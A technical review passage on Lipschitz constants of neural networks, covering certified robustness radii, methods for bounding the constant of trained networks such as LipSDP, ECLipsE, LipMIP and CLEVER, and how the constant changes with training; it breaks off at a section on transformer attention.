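# Lipschitz Bounds and Measurable Trustworthiness in Learned Models: The Research Directions

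## What a Lipschitz constant measures and what it is hoped to show

A Lipschitz constant is a number that limits how fast a function can change. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by some distance, from any starting point and in any direction, moves the output by at most L times that distance. The constant is named after Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), a professor of mathematics at Bonn, who stated a form of the condition in an 1864 study of Fourier series and later used it to say when a differential equation has exactly one solution. Machine-learning researchers use the idea because a trained neural network is also a function. It takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each thing the photograph might show.

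Machine learning's use of the Lipschitz constant began with a security problem. Biggio and colleagues in 2013, and Szegedy and colleagues independently in 2014, showed that an attacker can flip a classifier's answer by adding a small, carefully chosen change to the input. In the images Szegedy's group studied, the change was too faint to see. As a partial explanation, the group calculated upper limits on how much each layer of a network could amplify a change and found that they were large. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews the decade of work that followed, in which researchers tried to build networks whose amplification has a small, known limit.

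### The definition and the distances inside it

Write F for the network and x and x′ for two inputs. F is Lipschitz if some number L satisfies

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair x, x′,

and the smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant. The double bars stand for a length, and there is more than one way to measure length. Take a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, 3,072 numbers in all, each between 0 and 1. Now change every number by 0.01. The largest single change is 0.01. The Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squares, is about 0.55, and the plain sum of the changes is about 31. All three are legitimate distances, and the same network generally has a different constant under each. Units matter as well: if an engineer stores the pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the constant shrinks by a factor of 255 although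 the network does exactly what it did before. A Lipschitz constant quoted without its distances is therefore incomplete. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, go as far as defining a separate constant for each pairing of an input distance with an output distance. Unless a passage specifies otherwise, distances below are Euclidean.

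A global Lipschitz constant holds over all inputs, while a local one holds only within a stated region, usually a ball around one input. For example, the function x² has no global constant because it gets steeper without limit as x grows, but between −1 and 1 its constant is 2. When a network has both, the local constant is never larger than the global one and may be far smaller. It can therefore give a tighter bound on how much the output changes, but only for input changes that stay inside the region.

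In practice, nobody knows the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network, because computing it is NP-hard, so researchers work with estimates. An estimate that is too low can make a guarantee based on it false. This can happen if someone samples a thousand points near an input and records the steepest slope among them, since there may be a steeper spot between the samples. A proven upper bound is never lower than the true constant, so using it can make a guarantee more cautious than necessary but not false.

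The simplest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of the constants of its layers, because the constant of two layers applied in sequence is at most the product of their individual constants. Most layers multiply their input by a matrix of learned weights. The Lipschitz constant of such a layer is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has spectral norm 3. Between the matrices are simple nonlinear functions, the most common being ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has constant 1. Luo and colleagues correct some of the published constants for such functions. Earlier work had used 1 for the sigmoid, for instance, when the true value is ¼, which made the resulting bounds looser than necessary but still valid.

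That product can be much larger than the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. But together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The bound is tight only when the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, and these directions often differ.

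### From margin to certified radius

A classifier with ten classes outputs ten raw scores, called logits, and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin, M(x), is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. A wide margin suggests that small changes to the input won't change the prediction, and with a Lipschitz constant one can calculate how large a change is guaranteed to be safe.

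Suppose someone adds a change δ to the input. The vector of logits then moves by at most L · ‖δ‖. For the answer to change, some rival class has to catch up with the leader, so a gap of at least M has to close. The shortest route is to lower the leader by M/2 and raise the rival by M/2, and by Pythagoras that move has length √((M/2)² + (M/2)²) = M/√2. If the logits cannot travel that far, the answer cannot change. It follows that the prediction stays the same for every change with

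‖δ‖ < M(x) / (√2 · L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. In their conference tutorial *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, Delattre and Cao (2025) credit this form of the result to Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018). Luo and colleagues prove the version for other distances, in which 2 to the power 1 − 1/p replaces √2, and p is the exponent of the norm on both sides. The factor is √2 when p is 2. It rises to 2 for the largest-single-change distance, because lowering one score by M/2 and raising another by M/2 counts as a move of only M/2.

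A prediction with a margin of 0.8 and a Lipschitz constant L of 1 has a certified radius of 0.8/1.414, or 0.566. Researchers who work with small colour images commonly test at a radius of 36/255, or 0.141. This prediction passes that test, as would any with a margin above 0.2 when L = 1. These distances are small. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, a radius of 0.141 allows a shift of 36 levels in one colour value of one pixel, or about two-thirds of a level in each of the 3,072 values. A radius of 0.566 allows about 2.6 levels in each value.

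The margin alone can be a poor guide to robustness. Brau and colleagues plot how the margins of two networks shrink with distance from one photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images. An ordinary 56-layer network starts with a margin of 10.2 and loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07. The other is a 1-Lipschitz network, built so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1. Its certified radius at the same photograph is about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. The ordinary network loses margin at an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance, so by the same formula its Lipschitz constant must be above 100. Brau and colleagues chose this single photograph as an illustration, but one such case is enough to show that a large margin need not mean a robust prediction.

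The certificate has two limits. First, it gives only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, and the true distance may be much larger. The two are equal only in special cases, such as a two-class network whose score changes at a rate of exactly 1 as the input moves towards the boundary. Second, the certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. If the network mistakes a lorry for a ship, a certified radius of 0.566 means that it will also classify every input within that distance as a ship.

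For this reason researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that also have a certified radius of at least a stated size. At radius zero, this is ordinary accuracy. If a network classifies 700 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 450 of those 700 have a certified radius of at least 0.141, its certified accuracy at that radius is 45%. Each of the 450 comes with a proof, so no attack within that radius can push the network's accuracy on the 1,000 images below 45%. Its accuracy under attack may be higher, since some of the other 250 correctly classified images may be robust without a proof.

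The method's main attraction is that, once L is known, certifying an input takes little more computation than the one ordinary run of the network that gives the margin. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, often makes it harder to fool but gives no guarantee. Formal verification checks the network with a constraint solver, which needs more computation as the number of neurons grows. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote, works with any network, but Delattre and Cao say it takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs per input, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. In the results they present, however, smoothing certifies radii up to about 3, compared with about 0.5 for deterministic Lipschitz methods.

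### Why the constant alone carries no information

Multiplying every logit of a trained classifier by 10 changes none of its decisions, because the highest score is still the highest. Every distance between outputs becomes ten times larger, so L does too, and so does every margin. In the worked case, the margin goes from 0.8 to 8 and the constant from 1 to 10, so the certified radius is 8/(√2 · 10), which is still 0.566.

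Rescaling a classifier's scores can give it any positive Lipschitz constant without changing its robustness. A report that a training method "halved the Lipschitz constant" therefore means little without checking how the margins changed. A network that returns the same scores for every input has a constant of 0, but it is useless as a classifier. Much of the field works with 1-Lipschitz networks because fixing L at 1 settles the scale, so margins translate directly into distances in the input.

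The rescaling changes the network's stated confidence, although its decisions and certified radii stay the same. Most classifiers turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. With two classes, a margin of 0.8 becomes a stated confidence of 69%, and a margin of 8 becomes one of 99.97%. A Lipschitz constant therefore cannot contribute to honest confidence through its size alone.

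### The quantities that the constant is meant to inform

People who study Lipschitz bounds often have broader aims than defending image classifiers against attacks. In the doctoral thesis *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, which contains an earlier version of the survey, Luo (2025) names two challenges, robustness to small changes and generalisation to data from outside the training distribution, and ties both to systems that are reliable, resilient and "trustworthy". Luo uses "trustworthy" to cover transparency, ethics and alignment with intended use as well as technical robustness. A bound on sensitivity could address technical robustness at most. Testing the claim requires replacing "trustworthy" with measurable quantities, for which there are four candidates.

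The first is certified accuracy, which depends directly on the constant through the formula above. The second is calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Some researchers hope to shrink this gap by keeping the model smooth. The third is the detection of out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. The hope is that bi-Lipschitz maps, which neither stretch nor shrink distances beyond two fixed factors, might keep these inputs detectably far from familiar ones. The fourth is error under shift, the error rate once the data in use have drifted away from the training data. A small constant might cap this error in proportion to the drift.

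Only the first of these follows from the definition alone. Getting from "outputs change slowly" to "confidence is accurate" or "strange inputs stand out" requires further assumptions about the data, the training or the part of the network in question, and those assumptions may not hold.

### The open problems as their proposers state them

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan end their survey with three challenges. The first is to balance the tightness of a bound against the computation it takes. Delattre and Cao give the example of a 110-layer linear network whose true constant is about 235 and whose product bound is about 10¹⁰. A radius based on that product bound is about forty million times too small. Methods that track how the layers interact give tighter bounds but take far more computation, and the exact ones are practical only for small networks.

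Their second challenge is expressiveness, the range of functions a network can still represent once constrained. For example, a stack of ReLU layers with spectral norms of at most 1 cannot reproduce even the absolute-value function without flattening its slope somewhere. Researchers have found remedies for that case, including an activation function that sorts its inputs instead of cutting them off at zero. The third challenge is to extend certificates to other distances and to large architectures such as transformers, the design behind today's language models. Elsewhere in the survey, Luo and colleagues say that more work is needed on how the constant changes during training. A theory from Luo's group predicts that noise in the training steps steadily raises the upper bound, but they consider the behaviour with small batches of data still poorly understood.

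Brau and colleagues, by contrast, focus mainly on networks whose Lipschitz constant the designer fixes in advance. Several of their open questions are about construction. For ordinary weight matrices, engineers have optimisers that stay within the set of length-preserving matrices at each training step, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz throughout. They know of no equivalent for the kernels of convolutional layers, the small filters that slide across an image. One recent design, LipNeXt, avoids the difficulty by shifting the image and mixing its channels with ordinary matrices. Brau and colleagues are also more specific about expressiveness than Luo and colleagues. Mathematicians have proved that certain 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, but the question is open for functions with several outputs, such as classifiers, which have one output per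 class.

*Lipschitz Thinking* also raises two more practical questions. The first is how far adding computer-generated images to the training set can raise certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert found on CIFAR-10 that each doubling of the data raised it by only about 5%, and the reviewers doubt that this can continue indefinitely. The second is whether the certificate holds in practice, since its proof assumes exact real arithmetic but the program that computes it rounds. The standard method of estimating a spectral norm also approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small an L and therefore too large a radius.

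Delattre and Cao name only two open problems. They call the first the Lipschitz gap in transformers. Standard attention, the operation that updates each word or image patch using all the others, has no global Lipschitz constant, and the published replacements have bounds that grow with the length of the input. They argue that these bounds are vacuous at lengths in the thousands, and that the field needs a non-trivial attention layer with a constant of 1. The second problem is finding a single guarantee for models that take both images and text. Pixels vary continuously but words don't, and nobody has a distance that covers changes to both. They treat the other difficulties as known limitations of Lipschitz networks: lower accuracy, a need for more data and parameters, and layer designs that are hard to scale.

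According to Brau and colleagues, a survey by Zühlke and Kudenko in *ACM Computing Surveys* (2025) deals mostly with estimating the Lipschitz constant of networks that were not constrained during training. It therefore mainly addresses the first of Luo's challenges.

Transformers appear on all three lists, and the groups largely agree on what is wrong. Brau and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no one has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The choice of distance also troubles all three groups, whether the issue is "diverse norms", the edit distance between two texts (the number of characters or tokens one must insert, delete or replace), or the lack of a common measure for pictures and words. They disagree about tightness because they have different kinds of network in mind. A loose bound is the central obstacle for someone given a finished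 model. A designer who fixes every layer's constant at 1 has a usable bound from the start, and the main difficulty is then getting good accuracy and wide margins under that constraint. Looseness can still be a problem, since the network's true constant may be well below 1, which makes the certified radius smaller than it could be.

None of the lists includes calibration, the detection of unfamiliar inputs or error under shift, and these omissions matter more for the wider hope. Luo and colleagues link a small constant to good performance on new data through a bound on the gap between training error and error on fresh examples. But that bound assumes that the fresh examples come from the same source as the training set, and this assumption fails under shift. None of the three groups sets a numerical target for its problems either, such as the certified accuracy at a given radius that would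 count as success for a transformer, or the ratio of bound to true constant that would count as tight.

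## Computing tighter bounds for networks already trained

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a trained network's layers gives a valid upper bound for the whole network almost immediately. For most trained networks, that bound is so large that the certified radii are too small to be useful. Researchers have therefore looked for tighter provable bounds, and a few have given up the proof to gain speed.

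### The product bound and where it loses

The product bound needs the spectral norm of every weight matrix, which engineers find by power iteration. They start from a random vector, multiply it by the matrix and then by the matrix's transpose, rescale the result to length 1, and repeat. The vector turns towards the direction the matrix stretches most. For the matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second, a starting vector with equal coordinates gives an estimate of 2.15, which rises to 2.999 after one round.

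A convolution is also a matrix, but usually one too large to write out. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, showed that ordinary differentiation software can multiply by this matrix without writing it out. Once any constant offset is removed from the layer's output, the gradient of half the output's squared length is the vector that power iteration needs. Their program AutoLip uses this method and extends the product rule to any network the software can differentiate.

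A network with two hidden neurons shows how the product bound can be too large. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1. Its first layer maps x to (x, −x), which has spectral norm √2. Its last layer adds the two neurons' values, which also has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2. The last layer reaches its full stretch only if both neurons' values change by the same amount in the same direction, but the first layer always changes them in opposite directions.

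A stack of ten copies, each feeding its output into the next, still computes |x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1, but the product bound is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Merging the last layer of one copy with the first layer of the next does not lower this bound, because the merged matrix has spectral norm 2.

The product bound can also be much too large for trained networks. Scaman and Virmaux trained small networks, with 20 neurons per layer, on data with two input coordinates. With so few coordinates, a grid search over the inputs comes close to the true Lipschitz constant. For a 4-layer network, the product bound was 33 and the grid search gave 6.6. For a 10-layer network, the product bound was 19,248, over a thousand times the grid search estimate of 17.1.

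Their explanation is that neighbouring layers stretch their inputs most in different directions. If those directions are random, and each matrix has one dominant direction, a wide ReLU layer passes on at most about 1/π of the stretch. A network with five matrices has four ReLU layers between them, so the product bound could be about π⁴, or 97, times too large.

Scaman and Virmaux's second algorithm, SeqLip, recovers part of this loss. It cuts the network into pairs of neighbouring matrices and, for each pair, finds the on/off setting of the neurons between them that produces the most stretch. On the 10-layer network it lowered the bound from 19,248 to 2,463, still 144 times the grid-search value. An exact search tries every setting, which is feasible up to about 20 neurons per layer. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux approximate the maximum by gradient ascent. If the ascent misses the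 maximum, the result is too low and, as Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues point out in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), may fall below the true constant. This caveat applies to the image classifier AlexNet, the largest network Scaman and Virmaux tried, where SeqLip lowered the figure from 36 million to 5.45 million.

Combettes and Pesquet found another way to account for how neighbouring layers interact, and *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Pintore and Després, 2024) derives it again in a simpler form. The slope of a ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so we can write it as ½(1 + z) with z between −1 and 1. Multiplying out the whole network then gives a sum in which some neighbouring matrices multiply directly, so their stretches can cancel before we take norms. For |x| the sum has two terms. The matrices multiply to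 0 in the first, and the second gives the earlier product of norms, 2. The bound is the average of the two, 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant.

However, the number of terms doubles with every layer. Pintore and Després propose bounds that need less computation. These bounds use two other distances, the sum of the changes and the largest single change, for which a matrix norm is a sum of absolute values. One of the bounds was exact on a test network whose Lipschitz constant they knew from a formula.

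### What the hardness result rules out

When the on/off pattern of its ReLUs is fixed, a ReLU network is a product of matrices, and its slope is the spectral norm of that product. The Lipschitz constant is the largest such slope over all the patterns that some input produces. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns, so checking every one is infeasible even for 300 neurons, which allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

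Scaman and Virmaux proved that no fast method can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of every network, even with a single hidden layer, unless P = NP (which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and which few researchers believe). They started from the NP-hard problem of choosing numbers σ₁, …, σₙ between 0 and 1 to maximize a convex quadratic expression. They then built a network in which the on/off states of the neurons represent those numbers and the squared slope equals the expression. Every on/off pattern occurs for some input, so the square of the network's Lipschitz constant is the maximum of the expression. A fast method for computing Lipschitz constants would therefore also solve the quadratic problem quickly.

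The theorem applies only to computing exact values in the worst case. It does not rule out exact answers for particular networks, for small ones, or for networks with few inputs, where grid search works. It also does not rule out fast upper bounds, and it does not by itself limit how close they can come to the true constant. Scaman and Virmaux left open whether their AlexNet figures were near the true constant or far above it.

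### Replacing each neuron with an inequality

The best-known tighter method is LipSDP, by Fazlyab and colleagues. It replaces each neuron with an inequality that the neuron always satisfies, then looks for the smallest constant that follows from all the inequalities together.

The inequality restricts slopes. If φ is the neuron's nonlinear function, then for any two different inputs u and v

α ≤ (φ(u) − φ(v)) / (u − v) ≤ β,

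with α = 0 and β = 1 for ReLU. Write Δ for the change in a neuron's input and a for the change in its output. For ReLU the condition then becomes a(Δ − a) ≥ 0: the output moves in the same direction as the input, and no further.

In the |x| network, let the input change by d. The first neuron's input changes by d and the second's by −d. If their outputs change by a and b, the two constraints are

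a(d − a) ≥ 0 and b(−d − b) ≥ 0.

The output of the network changes by a + b, and the aim is to show that (a + b)² is at most ρd² for the smallest possible ρ. LipSDP gives each constraint a non-negative multiplier, doubles it, and adds it to (a + b)². The added terms are never negative, so any upper limit on the total is also an upper limit on (a + b)². With both multipliers equal to 1, the total is

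(a + b)² + 2a(d − a) + 2b(−d − b) = d² − (d − a + b)²,

which is at most d². So ρ = 1, and the Lipschitz constant is at most √ρ = 1. The bound is exact where the product bound was 2.

For a real network, a computer finds the multipliers. The total never exceeds ρd² exactly when the eigenvalues of one large matrix satisfy a certain condition. Minimising ρ under that condition is a semidefinite program, a type of problem whose global minimum solvers can find. Fazlyab and colleagues tried the method on random networks and on classifiers for Iris (a small table of flower measurements) and MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits). They report tighter bounds than any earlier method that they knew of. They also found that the bounds were much lower for MNIST networks trained for robustness.

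Changing one sign in the example shows the method's main weakness. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is again 1. Its output changes by a − b. The slope constraints allow d = 1, a = 1 and b = −1, which would change the output by 2, so no choice of multipliers can prove a bound below 2. No real pair of inputs produces these values, because only one of the two neurons is on at a time, but the constraints miss this because they describe each neuron separately.

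Fazlyab and colleagues tried to capture relations between neurons by adding a multiplier for every pair. This full-matrix version is wrong. Pauli and colleagues reported counterexamples to it, so *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) uses only one multiplier per neuron.

A small network shows the fault. Take ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which is 0 up to x = 0, climbs with slope 1 to reach 1 at x = 1, and then stays level. The two neurons' inputs always change by the same amount d. The extra constraint for the pair says that the difference between their output changes obeys the slope rule too:

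(a − b)(d − d) − (a − b)² ≥ 0.

When x goes from 0 to 1, a is 1 and b is 0, so the left side is −1 and the constraint is false. Using it anyway, with a multiplier of ½ and all other multipliers set to 0, "proves" that the constant is below any positive number, although the true constant is 1. Using one multiplier per neuron gives exactly 1 here.

Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the version with all the multipliers nearly matched a simple lower bound. Because of the mistake, that version can return numbers below the true constant, so the match is not evidence that it is tight. The versions with one multiplier per neuron or one per layer are still valid.

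### Solving the problem one layer at a time

LipSDP's matrix has a row for every neuron. According to Abdeen and colleagues, the computation needed for the semidefinite step grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies it by eight. But most of the matrix is zeros, because each layer connects only to its neighbours. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this pattern to split the large condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones. This loses no accuracy and saves more time on deeper networks.

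Xu and Sivaranjani's ECLipsE method of 2024 goes through the layers in order. For ReLU networks, it chooses the first layer's multipliers, Λ₁, and computes the matrix

X₁ = Λ₁ − ¼ Λ₁W₁W₁ᵀΛ₁,

where W₁ holds the first layer's weights. X₁ summarises everything that later layers need from the first one. The next layer uses it to compute a summary of its own, and so on to the end. If W is the last weight matrix and X the last summary, the algorithm finds the largest F for which X − F·WᵀW has no negative eigenvalue, and the bound is 1/√F.

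In the |x| network, setting both multipliers to 2 (they are scaled differently here than above) makes X₁ a two-by-two matrix of ones. WᵀW is the same matrix, so F and the bound are both 1.

Each step now involves only neighbouring layers, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to depth. However, the algorithm fixes a layer's multipliers before it has reached most of the later layers, so its bound can be looser than that of LipSDP, which chooses all the multipliers together. The algorithm still needs the summaries that link the layers. Abdeen and colleagues show that if one drops this link and solves a separate problem for each layer, the best answer for each layer is its squared spectral norm, and the result is the product bound again.

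The newer version, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025), bounds the Lipschitz constant inside a ball around one input. In a small ball, many neurons never switch between active and inactive. A ReLU has slope 1 if its input stays positive and slope 0 if its input stays negative, so the algorithm can replace the slope range from 0 to 1 with a single number. To find these neurons, it uses the layers it has already processed to bound how much each neuron's input can vary within the ball. It then narrows the slope ranges and moves on to the next layer.

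As the ball shrinks, the bound approaches the network's slope at the centre, which is the tightest bound possible. Xu and Sivaranjani report speed-ups of several orders of magnitude over earlier semidefinite methods. A variant that replaces each small optimisation with a formula is faster still, but its bounds are looser.

Local bounds are also tighter in the sign-change example, as long as the ball does not contain zero. Around x = 3 with radius 1, the first neuron of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is always on and the second is always off, so the bound is exactly 1. If the ball contains zero, both neurons can switch, and the bound is 2 again.

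### Working out which neurons can be on together

A method has to use the fact that the two neurons are never on at the same time to get 1 in that last case. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) do this with LipMIP, which uses a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. LipMIP gives each ReLU a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and adds constraints that tie the variable to the sign of the neuron's input. The solver then searches for the steepest slope that any actual input produces, and finds it exactly if given enough time.

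The solver branches by fixing one neuron on or off, bounding the slope in each case, and discarding the cases that cannot exceed the largest slope found so far. If it discards few cases, their number roughly doubles with each neuron, as expected from the hardness result. Stopping early still gives a valid upper bound, because the solver records the highest value that the unexplored cases could reach. Jordan and Dimakis measured distance by the sum of the changes and by the largest single change, so their figures are not directly comparable with the Euclidean ones above.

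Bound propagation is a related method that takes less computation. It computes a guaranteed range for each neuron's value, layer by layer, and then does the same for the slopes. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, each neuron's slope is between 0 and 1. The network's slope is the sum of the two, so its range is 0 to 2. If the region is split at x = 0, one neuron has slope 1 and the other has slope 0 on either side, so the bound on each half is exactly 1. Shi and colleagues (2022) combine bound propagation with this kind of splitting, measuring the size of a change by its largest coordinate. A user can stop whenever the bound is tight enough, but a large network may need many splits.

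The two small networks separate the methods. Both have a true constant of 1.

| Method | How the cost grows | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | Proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | In proportion to depth | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Combettes and Pesquet | Doubles with each layer | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| SeqLip, exact search | Doubles with each neuron in the widest layer | 1 | 2 | Yes |
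| LipSDP, one multiplier per neuron | Cube of the number of neurons | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| ECLipsE | In proportion to depth | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| LipMIP | At worst, doubles with each neuron | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Bound propagation with splitting | At worst, doubles with each split | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Steepest sampled slope | In proportion to the number of samples | 1 | 1 | No |

### Estimates from sampled slopes

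The last row of the table does well on both networks because their slope has the same size almost everywhere. In most networks the slope varies more, and a sample can miss the steepest place. CLEVER, which a team at IBM Research presented in 2018, is meant to correct for this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs. It draws batches of random points in a ball around an input, measures how steeply the margin changes at each point, and keeps the steepest value from each batch. It then fits a distribution to those maxima and uses the distribution's upper end as its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. Dividing the margin by this estimate gives the CLEVER score, an estimate of the distance within which no attack succeeds.

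The method runs on networks far too large for a semidefinite program, but Fazlyab and colleagues note that this kind of sampling does not guarantee an upper bound. Ian Goodfellow, one of the first researchers to study attacks on classifiers, objected more specifically that masked gradients inflate the score. A network with masked gradients is almost flat at nearly every point, so its gradients reveal little about how the output changes over a slightly longer distance. Some defences cause masking, on purpose or by accident.

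Suppose, for example, a function on the interval from 0 to 1 is flat except for one ramp of width 0.001, where it rises by 1. Its Lipschitz constant is 1,000. There is a 37% chance that a thousand random points all miss the ramp. If they do, the maximum slope in every batch is zero, and no distribution fitted to those maxima can recover the ramp. The estimated constant is then zero, and dividing the margin by it gives an infinite score.

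Rounding the input to 256 levels before it enters the network is even worse for CLEVER, because the gradient is then zero wherever it exists, although the output jumps between levels. CLEVER can rank networks whose slopes vary gradually, but its score is not a certified radius, and it is least reliable when a network's designer has tried to hide its gradients.

### How far apart the lower and upper bounds are

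A sampled slope is still useful as a lower bound, since the true constant is at least as large as any slope found. The gap between it and an upper bound shows how far off either bound could be. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured both bounds on ordinary trained networks. Their lower bound is the steepest slope at any training example, and their upper bound is the product of the layer norms.

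For ResNet50, a 50-layer classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, the upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant differ by about 40 orders of magnitude. The upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training. A gap this large leaves the true constant almost entirely undetermined, so Khromov and Singh looked for evidence that it is close to the lower bound.

Their clearest case is a toy classifier with two inputs, where they could sample a million points across the whole input region. The training data gave a lower bound of 135.8, the dense sample gave 144.2, and the product bound was 389.1. The classifier was steepest along the boundary between classes, and training examples are usually near it.

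For larger networks they had to search selectively. With ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, they took the 1,000 ImageNet examples with the steepest slopes and tested a million blends of them. The blends raised the slopes by less than a factor of 2. In the smaller networks where they tried adversarial images and data from other sources, these raised the lower bound only slightly.

They conclude that the lower bound is much closer to what they call the effective constant, which covers only inputs near the data. That is plausible, and the lower bound may be enough to describe how a network usually behaves, but it cannot support a certificate. An ImageNet input has 150,528 dimensions, so a million blends of known photographs cover very little of the input space, and an attacker can use inputs they don't cover. The evidence does suggest that most of the 40 orders of magnitude is slack in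 the product bound, so a better method could tighten the bound considerably.

The lower bound also takes a lot of computation. Khromov and Singh found that measuring the slope at all 1.2 million ImageNet training examples, for one saved copy of the network, takes almost as much computation as training the network from scratch, so they used 200,000 examples for ResNet50.

### How the constant changes with training and width

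Both the lower and upper bounds grow during training. In a fully connected network with layers 256 neurons wide, trained on a small one-dimensional version of MNIST, Khromov and Singh found that the lower bound rose 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold. In a network 65,536 neurons wide, the lower bound rose 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold. This wider network also moved far from its starting point, although one line of theory predicts that very wide networks stay close to theirs.

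Part of the growth may be harmless. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the logits get larger, so training tends to scale them up, and scaling alone does not change any certified radius. Scaling cannot explain all of the growth, because Khromov and Singh saw similar growth with squared error, which ties the outputs to fixed targets. But they tracked the Lipschitz constants without dividing by the margins, so their curves do not show whether the networks became easier to fool.

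It is also unclear whether the growth ever stops. Khromov and Singh's curves flatten late in training. Assuming a fixed step size and bounded gradients, they also derive an upper bound on the constant that rises in proportion to the number of training steps, but this does not show that the constant itself keeps rising. Luo models training as a random process and derives that the product bound grows without limit near convergence. These results can be compatible, because slow growth looks flat on a plot that ends after a fixed number of passes through the data. Longer runs that also record margins would help settle the question.

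Khromov and Singh found that widening convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, raised both bounds until the networks were just large enough to fit all their training data. Widening them further lowered both bounds. Test error followed the same curve, a pattern called double descent. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) reports the same peak in the product bound for convolutional networks and ResNets.

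A network that can barely fit its data has to bend sharply to pass through every example, while a wider one can fit the same examples more smoothly. Khromov and Singh suggest that this smoothing may be one reason few engineers limit the Lipschitz constant explicitly.

A small Lipschitz constant is not always a good sign, though. As more of the CIFAR-10 labels were shuffled, the constant at first rose because the network had to memorise exceptions, then fell once there were too many to memorise.

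### What a useful bound at modern scale would need

Under the certificate formula, a prediction can be certified at a radius of 36/255 only if the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most about five times the prediction's margin. With the AlexNet bound of 5.45 million, the margin would have to be more than a million.

Tighter bounds alone would not certify every prediction. The ordinary 56-layer network that Brau and colleagues examined loses its whole margin within about half of a 36/255 radius around their chosen photograph, so no valid method could certify the full radius there. Certifying that radius requires either training the network to be smoother or using photographs farther from the decision boundary, where a local bound can show that the slope is lower.

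The next obstacle is size. Going layer by layer removes the problem of depth, but the summary passed from each layer to the next is a matrix with one row and one column for each value the layer produces. The first convolution in ResNet50 produces 802,816 values for each image, so its matrix would have about 640 billion entries and take up roughly 5 terabytes. A practical method would have to store the matrix in a compressed form, for example by using the fact that a convolution applies the same small filter everywhere.

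Abdeen and colleagues use random projection, a form of compression, during training. They check LipSDP's condition only on randomly chosen low-dimensional subspaces, and report results on datasets as large as ImageNet. But a matrix can satisfy the condition on a random subspace and violate it elsewhere, so the trained network still needs a full certificate.

Wide and deep networks are also a problem in control engineering, where a bound on a network's sensitivity helps to prove that a robot or vehicle will stay stable. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, write that semidefinite certificates for such systems typically grow with the total number of neurons. They reduce the final condition so that its size depends only on the widths of the last two layers, and use a scalable Lipschitz estimate for the rest. Replacing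 the whole network with a single Lipschitz constant would take even less computation, but it discards information about how the network and the machine interact, and can make a stable system impossible to certify.

A convincing advance would be a proven local bound for an ordinary trained ResNet50 that is within a factor of about ten of the steepest slope anyone can find in the same ball. The bound would also have to be fast enough to compute that it could be tested on thousands of photographs. Publishing the steepest slope found, which is a lower bound, next to the proven bound would show readers how much room for tightening might remain. The goal has to change for transformers, because standard attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant, and Khromov and Singh could report only lower bounds for the vision transformer they trained on ImageNet.

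## Bounding attention and choosing a distance for text

The methods for tightening a bound assume that the network has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the attention layers in transformers break that assumption. Text also needs a different distance from those used for images, because a word can't change by 0.01.

### Why standard attention has no constant

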